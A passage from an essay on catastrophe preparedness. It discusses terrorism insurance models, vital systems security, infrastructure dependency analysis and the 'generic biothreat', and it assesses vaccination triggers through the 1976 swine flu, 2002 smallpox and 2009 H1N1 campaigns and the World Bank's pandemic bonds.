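The interviews suggest that the overlap goes further. An insurer that holds capital against the bomb that would do most damage to its portfolio, without asking how likely that bomb is, is practising preparedness, because it is building the ability to withstand an event whatever its probability. Insurers do this to stay solvent. Likelihood still matters when somebody decides which bombs are worth considering, as the remark about the skyscraper shows. Civil defence planners had the same problem when they chose what size of bomb to plan for.

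This also bears on the dispute with Beck. Collier, Elliott and Lehtonen (2021), in *Climate change and insurance*, report that Beck later accepted that private insurers could cover catastrophes, but expected the cover to be selective and fragile. RMS's own paper provides good evidence for that, quoting Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer ACE, who said that neither ACE nor any other company Greenberg knew of would offer terrorism cover unless the federal programme was renewed. By then RMS had been selling its probabilities for more than ten years, yet insurers were evidently still unwilling to do without the Treasury, although even a perfectly known probability would not have solved the problem of so much loss falling on a few blocks of Manhattan.

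Governments use the models for their own purposes, partly because they can't share what they know. If officials announced which threats they considered credible, terrorists could plan around them. In one arrangement that Cacciatori and colleagues describe, an insurance body does its own modelling and shows the results to officials, who won't confirm any detail but indicate whether the modelling is heading in the right direction. In another, a government department keeps the list of targets in a secure area, runs the model there and hands over only the results. Officials also learn from the modellers. One interviewee said that nobody in government thought about terrorist attacks in terms of economic loss until modellers showed officials which attacks the insurance scheme could cover and which the state would have to pay for.

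## Vital systems security: what preparedness protects

An insurer that holds capital against the worst bomb in a district is protecting its own solvency. Collier and Lakoff argue that during the twentieth century, American officials preparing for catastrophes settled on protecting the systems, such as power, transport, water and hospitals, whose failure would endanger collective life. They call efforts to find and reduce the vulnerability of these systems "vital systems security". This goal is more definite than protecting "the country", which is too vague to help anyone choose between a generator and a vaccine.

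Collier and Lakoff (2021), in *The government of emergency*, credit the idea to experts in obscure government offices during the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Cold War. Officials now discuss pandemics, cyberattacks and climate disasters as events that might disrupt vital systems, though these threats otherwise have little in common.

### Territory, population and vital systems

According to Cultural Anthropology's *The Generic Biothreat, or, How We Became Unprepared*, a study guide to an article by Lakoff, vital systems security has joined two older forms, the security of the sovereign state and the security of the population. The first protects a state's territory against enemies, and the second protects its population against the recurring harms that Farr counted and Foucault wrote about.

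| Form of security | Threat | Knowledge officials need | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Hostile states | Intelligence about an enemy's forces and intentions | Armies, fortifications, alliances |
| Population | Regular misfortunes, such as disease and accidents | Statistics from many years | Sanitation, routine vaccination, social insurance |
| Vital systems | Rare events that could stop a system people depend on | Enactment, and maps of how systems depend on one another | Spare capacity, stockpiles, response plans |

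Smallpox can be treated as a threat to the state, to the population or to vital systems. An intelligence officer asks who still has the virus and might use it. A public health statistician looks up the yearly number of cases, finds that it has been zero since the late 1970s, and has nothing further to calculate. A planner concerned with vital systems asks how many infected people Atlanta's hospitals could admit before they stopped functioning, a question that has an answer even if nobody ever releases the virus.

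The difference mattered in 2020, when governments set out to "flatten the curve" of COVID-19 cases. Suppose that 10,000 people in a city will each need a hospital bed for ten days, and the city has 1,000 beds. If the patients arrive evenly over fifty days, 200 come in each day and they need 2,000 beds. If they arrive over a hundred days, they need only 1,000, and the hospitals can treat everyone. Lakoff told Nucho in *Succeeding through Failure* that closing schools and businesses early in the pandemic was meant to keep cases within hospitals' capacity rather than to reduce the total number. Lakoff sees the same thinking in the category of "essential workers", the people who keep critical infrastructure running.

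The two kinds of security were closer than this suggests. Patients who get a bed are less likely to die, and a slower epidemic leaves more time to develop a vaccine, so a statistician who cared only about the death rate also had good reason to flatten the curve. But a planner who cared only about the hospitals could stop once the city had enough beds, while the statistician would want to continue because 10,000 people would still be falling seriously ill.

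### Dangers that come with the pipes

In *Vital Systems Security*, Collier and Lakoff (2015) call this form of security "reflexive biopolitics". Biopolitics is Foucault's word for governing the biological life of a population, including its births, illnesses and deaths. Beck's term "reflexive" refers to the dangers that modern institutions produce.

Water supply shows how the two fit together. When Farr was compiling the life table, many English households took their water from wells and pumps that could give them cholera but did not need electricity. Engineers have since connected whole cities to treated water, which has saved a great many lives, but those cities now depend on electric pumps, so a power cut can interrupt their supply. An official who installs backup generators at the waterworks is therefore dealing with a danger that earlier public health officials helped to create.

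Medicine and food have similar weak points. In *The Problem of Securing Health*, Collier and Lakoff mention American patients who suffered complications from a blood thinner in 2008 because of problems in the Chinese supply of pig intestines, its raw material. Most of those patients probably didn't know that the drug came from pigs.

"Reflexive" describes some threats better than others. Earthquakes and influenza existed long before modernization, which has mainly made millions of people dependent on systems that an earthquake can break or an epidemic can leave without staff. When a pathogen is engineered in a laboratory, the threat itself is also modern. Beck saw risks that insurance and public works could not manage. Collier and Lakoff point to other tools that officials have been inventing for decades, though Lakoff conceded to Nucho that it "remains to be seen" whether they are sufficient.

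### Finding the weak points

Some of the tools for protecting vital systems came from people who wanted to destroy them. Between the world wars, air-power theorists looked for the targets whose loss would cripple an enemy's industry. After 1945, US Air Force analysts studied why Germany had kept producing weapons under massive bombing. They concluded that German industry had spare capacity and could substitute one critical input for another. American planners then assessed their own country as a target for Soviet bombers and tried to give it the same advantages.

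The method has changed less than the threats. Alderson (2024), in slides from the US Naval Postgraduate School, sets out the premise of current work on infrastructure in much the same order:

1. Planners list the vital systems. The official American definition of critical infrastructure, which Alderson (2025) quotes, covers systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on matters such as security or the economy. A system therefore gets on the list because of what would happen without it, however unlikely its failure is.
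2. They trace what each system needs from the others. A hospital needs electricity, water, oxygen deliveries and nurses, the waterworks needs electricity, and some of the nurses need the bus.
3. They model the whole network and remove parts of it, to find the ones whose loss would stop the rest.
4. They fill the gaps with spare capacity, substitutes and stockpiles, and write plans for keeping one failure from causing others.

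Critical parts are hard to find because parts that can be lost safely one at a time can be critical in combination. Suppose ten hospitals get their electricity through two substations, either of which could carry the full load, and four of the hospitals share a single cable beyond the substations. Losing the cable would black out four hospitals, while losing one substation would black out none, so a planner who tests the parts one at a time will rank the cable first and the substations last. But losing both substations would black out all ten hospitals, and a single flood might do that if they stand beside the same river.

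"Sometimes There is No 'Most-Vital' Arc" (Alderson and three colleagues, 2013) makes this point more generally. An arc is a link in a network, and which part of a network matters most depends on how many parts fail together. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because a network of 1,000 parts has about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Somebody has to decide how many simultaneous failures to consider, and that takes a rough judgement of likelihood, as it does when insurers choose which bombs to consider.

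### A ranking but no budget

Planners can still make considerable progress without an explicit probability. Suppose a city is preparing for a two-week power cut and would pay up to $5 million to prevent one death. The table gives invented figures for four measures, each preventing deaths that the others would not. The last column shows how likely such a power cut would have to be, over the life of the equipment, for the measure to be just worth its cost.

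| Measure | Cost | Deaths prevented if the power fails | Deaths prevented per $1 million | Break-even chance of a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators at the waterworks | $2 million | 200 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Generators at the hospitals | $5 million | 100 | 20 | 1% |
| Fuel depot | $10 million | 40 | 4 | 5% |
| Second power line | $100 million | 40 | 0.4 | 50% |

The four measures rank in the same order at any probability, because they all deal with the same event. The waterworks generators are worth buying even if the chance of a power cut is only 1 in 500, so officials who disagree widely about the danger can still agree to buy them. The case for preparedness is most convincing for measures like these, which are cheap and prevent a great deal of harm.

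The city can't use the table to decide how much to spend, because the right budget depends on the chance of a power cut. It could be nothing, $2 million, $117 million or something in between. The ranking also holds only within one kind of event. A city choosing between generators and a defence against truck bombs would face the budget office's problem again.

Officials may not learn from experience when to stop preparing, either. Lakoff told Nucho that "preparedness succeeds even when it fails", because officials tend to respond to a failure with more exercises, more vulnerability assessments and better warning systems, without asking whether preparedness was the right approach. This criticism applies more to institutions than to the method, since a city could use the break-even column to turn down the second power line if it had the missing probability.

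Vital systems security also has a narrower aim than keeping infrastructure in good condition. Lakoff distinguishes maintenance from preparing for a disruptive event. For example, a waterworks can have excellent generators but leaking pipes. Lakoff adds that in the United States, keeping energy and transport running in an emergency attracts broader political agreement than providing welfare does. This helps explain why health officials who wanted money began to describe disease in security terms.

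### Disease without a named pathogen

*The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared* (Lakoff, 2008) argues that over three decades American officials came to see infectious disease as a problem of preparedness as well as prevention. In 1976, when a new strain of swine influenza appeared at an army base, public health authorities had no established way of handling an event whose likelihood and consequences were unknown. Military and civil defence planners did, and Lakoff traces how their techniques entered public health.

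Lakoff's interview with Mahajan in *Casualties of preparedness* identifies two groups who linked emerging diseases with biodefence. Specialists in international health had watched AIDS overturn the belief that modern medicine had beaten infectious disease, and by the late 1980s they expected new diseases to keep emerging. In the late 1990s, biodefence officials worried about what had happened to the Soviet Union's anthrax and smallpox. D. A. Henderson, who had led the global smallpox vaccination campaign, was among those who proposed using preparedness techniques for emerging diseases too. Collier and Lakoff report that after the anthrax letters of 2001, federal spending on civilian biodefence research rose about twenty-sixfold, from $294.8 million that year to $7.6 billion in 2005.

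Lakoff emphasizes scenario-based exercises, which made officials feel the urgency of an event that had not happened and showed them where their response would fail. In *Dark Winter*, a June 2001 exercise that preceded the smallpox vaccination campaign, former officials played members of the National Security Council responding to a simulated release of smallpox in three shopping malls. A hospital that runs out of beds in a smallpox exercise would also run out in one about influenza or plague, so planners can learn about the hospital without knowing which pathogen will come. Lakoff calls the biothreat generic in this sense.

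Planners like measures that work against many causes because such measures are more likely to be useful. Suppose that ten pathogens, including the smallpox virus, each have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an epidemic in a given year. The chance of at least one epidemic is nearly 5 per cent. Extra hospital beds would help in any of these epidemics, but smallpox vaccine would help only against smallpox.

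However, specific measures usually work better against the disease they target. Suppose every epidemic would kill the same number of people, the beds would prevent 10 per cent of the deaths in any of them, and the vaccine would prevent 90 per cent of the deaths from smallpox. If all ten diseases are equally likely, the beds are slightly better for the same money, since ten times 10 is more than 90. If smallpox is twice as likely as each of the other nine, the vaccine is better, by 180 to 110. A planner who favours generic measures needs to know less about probabilities than one who prepares for a single disease, but doubling one very uncertain probability was enough here to reverse the choice.

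American policy has included both specific and generic measures. Collier and Lakoff describe a continuing dispute over whether to build defences against known agents, such as anthrax and smallpox, or measures that would also work against unknown ones. The Strategic National Stockpile, set up in 1999, initially held mostly specific products, including anthrax and smallpox vaccines and botulism antitoxin. Hospital surge capacity, the ability to take in far more patients than usual, is among the most generic measures.

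### Who benefits from "dual use"

Supporters of biodefence spending also argue that the money will do some good even if no attack comes, because a stronger public health system could deal with natural outbreaks. They call this "dual use", a phrase that also refers to research with both beneficial and harmful applications.

Local health departments developed syndromic surveillance after physicians failed to detect an outbreak. It looks for unusual patterns in data such as sales of over-the-counter drugs, without waiting for a diagnosis. In the late 1990s, national security experts saw that it might also detect a biological attack. Both groups wanted the data, but Lyle Fearnley, whose research Collier and Lakoff summarize, found that they wanted different algorithms. Security planners wanted a very sensitive algorithm, because any anomaly might be the start of a catastrophe. Local officials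 had to investigate the alarms, most of them false, with staff they needed for actual cases of disease. One early developer of the method complained, "We have 80 percent of the nation covered but we really have nothing covered."

So a system can in principle be useful for two purposes even if it is designed mainly for one. Biodefence money may still have helped ordinary public health, since a laboratory that can identify anthrax can presumably identify more common bacteria. But a health department could have spent the same money directly on vaccination or prenatal care, so supporters need a stronger reason for choosing biodefence than an incidental benefit to those services.

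Critics also object that preparedness draws attention away from the conditions that make people ill. Cultural Anthropology's guide lists poverty, poor housing and limited access to health care among the things biopreparedness leaves out. Some of these omissions can weaken the emergency response itself, as in two cases where planners relied on clinics or public trust that they had done nothing to provide. In post-Soviet Georgia, according to Erin Koch's research, foreign organizations introduced a standard tuberculosis programme partly because it was supposed to work without wider social reform. The programme ran into trouble because clinics had decayed and doctors had trained in quite different methods. During an avian influenza cull in Cairo, households that depended on their poultry and distrusted the government's promises of compensation hid their birds.

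### Before, during and after

In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, the geographer Ben Anderson distinguishes preparedness from two policies that people often confuse with it. The three differ in the stage at which they intervene. Pre-emption acts before a definite threat has formed. Precaution acts on an identified threat, even though the science may still be uncertain, and tries to halt it before the damage becomes irreversible. Preparedness deals with the aftermath of an event and tries to stop the effects from spreading through the systems people depend on.

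Anderson's main example of pre-emption is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed an American strategy document calling for action against threats "before they are fully formed". Precaution includes moratoriums on new technologies and cuts in carbon emissions. For preparedness, Anderson describes the rest centres, evacuation points and backup business premises that British cities set up around the time of the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, none of which would prevent a flood or a bombing.

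A vaccine can be used for precaution or preparedness. Vaccinating everybody to stop a suspected epidemic from starting is precaution, while storing the same doses for use after an outbreak is preparedness. One policy can also increase the demand for another. The planned invasion of Iraq, a form of pre-emption, was one reason for the smallpox vaccination campaign, a form of preparedness.

The classification works only once someone specifies the event. In the introduction, Anderson mentions the culling of birds as one way Western states prepared for avian influenza. Culling is preparedness if the event is an outbreak among poultry, because it comes afterwards and limits the effects. If the event is a human pandemic, culling is an attempt to prevent it, which is precaution by Anderson's definitions. Officials who argue about whether a cull is proportionate may well have different events in mind.

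### Does emergency government suspend the law?

Many critics regard emergency government as dangerous in itself. The German jurist Carl Schmitt held that a sovereign must be able to set the legal order aside in a crisis. In *State of Exception* (2005), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued that such suspensions had become a normal technique of government. Adey, Anderson and Graham describe in *Governing Emergencies* how this claim came to dominate critical writing after the "war on terror" began. To a reader of Agamben, a government that is always preparing for the next catastrophe seems to have a permanent excuse to escape the law.

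Collier and Lakoff reply that vital systems security does not require extraordinary executive powers. A government can map its electricity grid, stockpile vaccine and write a hospital plan under ordinary legislation and budgets. Where officials will need to act fast, legislators can grant them specific powers in advance.

Collier (2018), in *Security, Economy, Population*, traces this arrangement to the American response to the Great Depression. In 1933 President Roosevelt took on emergency powers that the Supreme Court soon found unconstitutional. He did so, Collier argues, because the federal government had no other way to act quickly. Reformers then tried to create other ways. In normal times, Congress delegated standby powers to expert agencies, usually kept oversight of them, and sometimes protected them from the president. The Banking Act of 1935, for example, gave the Federal Reserve's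 board more discretion but shielded it from presidential interference. Collier therefore sees expert agencies as an alternative to the state of exception, and worries more about leaders who attack them.

This is a good answer on the question of law, but it is less reassuring about power, since legislators can grant an agency very wide powers that courts and voters find hard to control. Collier accepts that standby powers raise legal and even constitutional questions, but regards these as disputes about particular statutes, which courts can hear. The disagreement also comes partly from the choice of cases. The writers who followed Agamben drew heavily on the "war on terror", much of which Anderson would class as pre-emption, while Collier and Lakoff study stockpiles and mobilization plans. Both groups can be right about their own material. Adey and colleagues take roughly this view when they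 treat the state of exception as one of several ways to govern emergencies.

COVID-19 was a harder case for Collier and Lakoff, because governments confined people to their homes in the name of protecting hospitals. Lakoff told Mahajan that preparedness had concentrated on early detection and containment, and gave officials little help in deciding when to impose a lockdown or reopen schools. Legislators can settle beforehand who may close schools, but unless someone has also agreed on what evidence would justify closing them, the decision still rests on one official's judgement during the emergency.

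## Early warnings and triggers: deciding before the numbers arrive

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that sets off a planned action. Before an epidemic, a city might decide to close its schools once patients fill 80 per cent of its hospital beds, so that it doesn't have to debate the closure during one. The hard part is choosing the condition. By the time the hospitals are that full, the city will know a good deal about the disease, but closing the schools may no longer achieve much.

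Lakoff contrasts two kinds of device that health officials use to decide when to act. An actuarial device, such as Farr's life table, uses records of many past cases. A sentinel device warns of a danger before its size is known. A miner who sees a canary collapse learns there is gas in the tunnel but not how much, and should leave without waiting to find out. Lakoff's examples of sentinel devices include syndromic surveillance and a Google-funded project that tests African bush meat for new viruses.

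### From an alarm to an order for vaccine

A sentinel device gives officials little idea of what will happen next, so health agencies connect it to rules about who decides and what they do. For the H1N1 influenza of 2009, the chain had four links:

1. Doctors and laboratories raised the alarm. Dozens of people had apparently died of a respiratory illness in Mexico, and cases were appearing across the United States.
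2. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) appointed an Emergency Committee of influenza experts, under a set of international rules that countries had recently revised.
3. The committee compared the reports with WHO's definitions of its pandemic alert phases and recommended a phase.
4. The phase told national governments when to activate their own plans, which for many included contracts to buy vaccine.

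Officials could complete all four steps without knowing how deadly the virus was. The fatality ratio is deaths divided by infections, and early in an outbreak officials can count deaths much more easily than infections. Epidemiologists call this the denominator problem.

An outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, shows how much an estimated death rate depends on the number of infections counted. In early 1976, doctors there traced thirteen illnesses to a new influenza virus. One of the thirteen recruits died, a death rate of 8 per cent. Blood tests then suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits, most of whom had hardly noticed, which would put the rate as low as 0.2 per cent. One death is far too few to support either figure. A virus that kills 8 per cent of the people it infects would be a historic disaster, and officials had to decide within weeks what to do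 about this one.

### Fort Dix, 1976

The virus was a swine influenza related to the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The federal health secretary who took office in 1977 asked two Harvard scholars, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out how the government had responded. *The Swine Flu Affair* reconstructs what officials knew at each stage.

| Date in 1976 | Decision | Evidence at the time |
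|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Look for more cases | Four cases at Fort Dix, one of them fatal |
| 10 March | Advisers recommend making vaccine and planning how to give it | Thirteen illnesses and up to 500 infections, all at Fort Dix |
| Late March | President Ford announces a plan to vaccinate the whole population | No new evidence |
| 1 October | Vaccination begins | Still no second outbreak |
| 16 December | Vaccination stops | More than 40 million people vaccinated, a possible side effect, and no epidemic |

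Most of the advisers who met on 10 March privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they didn't tell one another, because they regarded these figures as personal judgement rather than science. David Sencer, the director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote in a memorandum that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza. When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked for the probability, an official replied that it was unknown. Mathews reasoned that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, which was enough to act on. That morning he wrote to the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans.

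Neustadt and Fineberg point out that the advisers' odds concerned the spread of the virus, not its severity. If the chance of a pandemic was 2 per cent, and the chance that it would be as bad as 1918 was another 2 per cent, the chance of a second 1918 was 1 in 2,500. Within five days, odds of roughly this kind had become a forecast of a million deaths.

Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, later explained why the odds had seemed unimportant. There might or might not be a pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme, and of these four combinations only a pandemic without a programme involved avoidable harm to health. If a false alarm harms nobody, any probability above zero justifies vaccination.

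The vaccine turned out to harm some people. By December doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among people who had received it. The early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times more likely. The risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death was 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that comes to roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

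Despite these numbers, the advisers may still have been right in March. At the same rate, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. If the chance of a pandemic was 2 per cent, the programme could be expected to save more lives than it took as long as the vaccine would prevent more than about 5,400 deaths in a pandemic. That is not many for a pandemic, although the calculation leaves out people who were paralysed and survived. By December the virus had not reappeared for ten months. If the chance had fallen to, say, 1 in 10,000, the vaccine would have had to prevent more than a million deaths. The case for vaccination had become much weaker, but the government had not planned when to reconsider it.

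Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism was that Sencer had treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision with a two-week deadline, when the deadline applied only to making it. The deadline arose because manufacturers grew the virus in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. Russell Alexander, another of the advisers, had asked on 10 March at what point the government should stop and stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, and nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have settled in advance what evidence would change their course. They suggested an automatic trigger for the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

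CDC staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine but rejected the idea because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, while influenza makes people ill within days and spreads by air travel. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that sceptical states later said they could have vaccinated their residents within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody tested that claim, and two months might well have been too slow. Waiting for a trigger before vaccinating would have avoided nearly all the harm of 1976, but in a real pandemic the delay might have led to many deaths.

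In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the programme they helped to run. They argue that a quiet spring was not reassuring, because in 1918 months passed between an outbreak at an army base in April and the widespread outbreaks of late summer. They concede that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate, but maintain that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. Their 1918 example gives good reason to have vaccine ready by autumn, but less reason to continue vaccinating in December.

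The episode also complicates Collier and Lakoff's explanation that health authorities had no established way of handling an event of unknown likelihood. The advisers had rough estimates but were reluctant, as professionals, to voice them. Sencer was proud that he had refused to put a number on the danger. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted experts to state such numbers, mainly because experts who give different figures have to explain why they differ.

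### Smallpox without an outbreak

The smallpox vaccination campaign of 2002 and 2003 aimed to reach up to ten million health and emergency workers. It began without an alarm from any sentinel device, and nobody had found a case. The government's advisers knew the risk of the vaccine but not the chance of an attack.

Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, took a way round this problem. Meltzer, who worked at the CDC, asked how likely an attack would have to be before a given person should accept the vaccine. The answers differed enormously from one person to another:

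- **A member of the public.** Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that infects 1,000 people at the start. Among 280 million Americans, any one person's chance of being in that first group is about 1 in 2.8 million, which is lower than the risk of serious harm from the vaccine.
- **A health worker.** Vaccination makes sense if the chance of such an attack is above 1 in 1,000 and the worker's chance of then meeting an infectious patient is above 1 in 100.
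- **An outbreak investigator.** Someone who would have a 1 in 2.5 chance of meeting an infectious patient should accept the vaccine if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 16,000.

A nurse who doesn't know whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 can't do much with the second threshold. Meltzer's results for people already exposed to the virus are more useful. For them, vaccination is worth the risk under almost any assumptions, because the vaccine can still work after exposure. Waiting for a first case is therefore much less dangerous with smallpox than with influenza. The government could vaccinate a small number of investigators, store the rest of the vaccine, and make the first confirmed case the trigger for using it.

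That is close to what happened, though nobody planned it. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*, a comment on the safety data, cites an official count of 38,004 civilian vaccinations by 25 July 2003 and 1,575 more over the following year. The total of 39,579 is about 0.4 per cent of ten million. One study gives a higher count, 64,600. The armed forces vaccinated about 730,000 people by January 2005.

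The civilian campaign fell far short of the government's target. Its success is harder to judge by Meltzer's thresholds, and 40,000 may have been closer to the right number than ten million. But Meltzer calculated only each person's own risk, and a hospital that loses its nurses to smallpox also can't care properly for its other patients. How much risk nurses should take for others is the kind of question Collier and Lakoff consider political rather than technical.

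Some of the risk also fell on people who had not agreed to it. The vaccine contains a live virus, and *Secondary and Tertiary Transmission of Vaccinia Virus from US Military Service Member* describes a case in which it spread from a vaccinated service member to other people. The campaigns for health workers did not formally end until January 2008.

### H1N1, 2009

Influenza planners had learned from earlier scares to write down their triggers beforehand. WHO's guidance defined alert phases by how far a virus had spread. In late April 2009 WHO declared Phase 4, and on 29 April it moved to Phase 5, when national authorities were to stop preparing and start responding. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, told health ministers to activate their pandemic plans immediately. On 11 June she announced Phase 6, a global pandemic.

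None of these phases depended on how many people the virus killed. The guidance defined a pandemic as sustained community outbreaks in more than one region of the world and did not mention severity. In early July, epidemiologists were still asking for blood surveys to find out how many people had caught the virus. By then, governments in Europe and North America had activated their vaccine contracts because manufacturers needed the summer to produce the doses.

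According to Lakoff, the United States spent $1.6 billion on 229 million doses, about $7 each. Production ran late, and in the early autumn people who couldn't get the vaccine accused officials of poor planning. By the following April, the *Washington Post* reported that millions of doses might have to be thrown away. France spent an estimated €500 million and vaccinated only 10 per cent of its population, or roughly €80 per person vaccinated. The virus had proved mild for most people, and that winter France, Germany and England tried to renegotiate their contracts and sell spare doses cheaply to poorer countries.

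Critics then used actuarial reasoning against the whole response. At a Council of Europe hearing in January 2010, the German epidemiologist Ulrich Keil read out the causes of Germany's 827,155 deaths in 2007. About 359,000 people had died of cardiovascular disease, 217,000 of cancer, 4,968 in traffic accidents, 461 of HIV/AIDS, and none of SARS or avian influenza. Other critics compared France's spending on the vaccine with its hospitals' deficits and its budget for cancer care.

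The zero in Keil's list proves very little. Nobody could have predicted the 1918 pandemic from a similar list for 1917. Keil also chose the reference class that suited the argument, since influenza pandemics do have a base rate. They had occurred in 1918, 1957 and 1968, so another in 2009 was no great surprise. But nobody could tell from the record whether it would resemble 1918 or be far milder. Keil's figures were a better argument about priorities, because heart disease was certain to kill hundreds of thousands of Germans the next year and some of the money might have helped them.

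Other critics alleged corruption. WHO had dropped severity from its guidance only months before the virus appeared, which looked suspicious in hindsight. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* revealed that vaccine manufacturers had paid leading influenza experts as consultants. A Council of Europe report the same week suggested that undisclosed conflicts of interest had tainted WHO's deliberations and complained of wasted money and unjustified fear.

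Chan commissioned a review chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the inquiry into the events of 1976. The committee reported in May 2011 and cleared WHO's experts of exaggerating the danger. It argued that critics should judge a decision by "what was known at the time", and that severity was still very uncertain well after countries had to order vaccine.

Lakoff interprets the quarrel as a clash between two styles of reasoning. In this reading, the critics expected a decision based on calculated risk, and when they found that WHO had not made one, they assumed that someone had paid to influence the experts. This fits Keil's testimony well but is less convincing about the consultants' fees. Anyone who doubted Farr could check the life table against the census, but an Emergency Committee that acts before the numbers are available is asking the public to trust its judgement. It therefore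 has more reason than an actuary to disclose who pays its members.

The review committee's defence answers objections to the vaccine orders placed in the spring and summer well, but it does not explain why France ran a mass vaccination campaign in the autumn, when the virus already looked mild. Officials had written many of the pandemic plans with a much deadlier avian influenza in mind, and a trigger based only on spread set off the same plans for a mild virus. President Sarkozy defended the campaign as a precaution, saying he would always rather be too prudent than not prudent enough. With separate triggers for ordering the vaccine and for using it, as Neustadt and Fineberg had proposed thirty years earlier, France could have bought early and still decided against a mass campaign.

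### Bonds that waited for a death count

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 in West Africa, the World Bank set up a fund to get money quickly to poor countries facing an outbreak. Most of the money was to come from pandemic bonds, which the bank sold in 2017. Investors lent money for three years in return for interest. If a pandemic met the bonds' conditions in that time, they lost some or all of the loan, and the money went to the affected countries. Together with similar contracts called swaps, the bonds provided up to $425 million of cover.

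The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which an outbreak had to meet.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Cases | A running total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in the countries that the bank serves |
| Spread | More than one country with at least 20 deaths each |
| Confirmation | Confirmed cases make up more than 20 per cent of the total |
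| Growth | The number of cases is rising exponentially |

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The bonds' twelve-week period had begun on 31 December, when China reported the outbreak, and ended on 24 March. The growth test needed two more weeks of data, from 31 March to 13 April, and the firm that did the calculation confirmed the result a few days later. On 27 April, 88 days after WHO's declaration, the fund allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money arrived by the end of September.

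The total is odd because the bank had divided the cover into two classes. According to the trade publication Artemis, investors in the safer class, worth $275 million, could lose at most 16.67 per cent to a coronavirus, or about $45.84 million. Investors in the riskier class lost all of their $150 million.

Ebola had already exposed the problem with these terms. By July 2019 an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed about 1,700 people, but the bonds paid nothing because no second country had recorded 20 deaths. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) counts the bonds as a failure and quotes harsh verdicts on them, including one from Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, who said of the scheme, "It waits for people to die." The paper also cites WHO's estimates that an effective response to the 2014 epidemic would have cost $5 million in the first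 month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that. On those figures, a four-month delay makes an effective response about a hundred times as expensive.

The World Bank replies that the poorest countries had only 0.62 per cent of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid out, so the money reached them early in their own epidemics. This is a fair point, although countries that could test few people would also have reported few cases. The payout was larger than the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums, but that was because the pandemic was exceptionally severe, and the fund had been set up to provide money quickly.

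The bank used counted deaths because investors want to know in advance how likely they are to lose their money, and they want a condition that nobody can manipulate. It chose the triggers with WHO from historical data on each disease, which is ordinary actuarial practice. *Consider inequality*, a 2020 article, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions. A bond that paid on a WHO declaration would have released money in January, but its investors would have had to trust the judgement of an expert committee, and the dispute over H1N1 had shown how quickly that trust can break down.

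The fund also had a smaller pool of cash that did not depend on the bonds. This pool paid $61.4 million towards two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, including $50 million for the one that did not trigger the bonds. A committee decided on these payments, and the money could be paid out within days of its approval, much faster than under the formula. The bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020.

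### Who pays for a false alarm or a late response

A lower trigger makes officials less likely to act too late, but they will act on more false alarms. These two errors harm different people, which is one reason people disagree about where to set the trigger.

The false alarm of 1976 did the most harm to the few hundred people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome. Nobody had told them about this small risk when they were vaccinated against a disease that never came. Taxpayers lost about $135 million, and Sencer lost his job. The CDC's reputation also suffered, which Neustadt and Fineberg considered a danger to the public because people might ignore the agency's next warning. In 2009 the loss was mostly money, which the health services could have used for other things.

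In *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (2024), Burke and Schleunes argue that the alarm of 1976 did far more damage. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus genetically indistinguishable from strains that had died out twenty years earlier spread around the world. Burke and Schleunes think that laboratories thawed old samples for vaccine research after the American programme began, and that one of the samples escaped. A leading Chinese virologist later disclosed that the Chinese military had run large H1N1 vaccine studies in 1976. The evidence is circumstantial, but a virus that barely changed in twenty years was very probably frozen during that time. If they are right, the fear of a pandemic caused one that killed people far from Fort Dix.

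Officials tend to fear doing too little more than doing too much. Sencer advised in his memorandum that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. A senior colleague warned him how it would look if a pandemic came and the vaccine was still in the refrigerator. Yet after both 1976 and 2009, critics mainly blamed officials for doing too much, partly because the 1976 virus never spread and the 2009 pandemic was milder than officials had feared. In 2009 people at first complained that the vaccine was late, but the complaints faded when the autumn wave passed without a catastrophic number of deaths.

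Delay harms the people who fall ill before help arrives, and with the pandemic bonds those people lived in some of the poorest countries. Investors would have lost money in a false alarm, and the requirement to count deaths in two countries protected them well against one. The fund's steering body included Haiti and Liberia, two of the countries that stood to lose from a late payment, but only Australia, Germany and Japan had a vote.

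## Checklists, exercises and indices: how preparedness is measured

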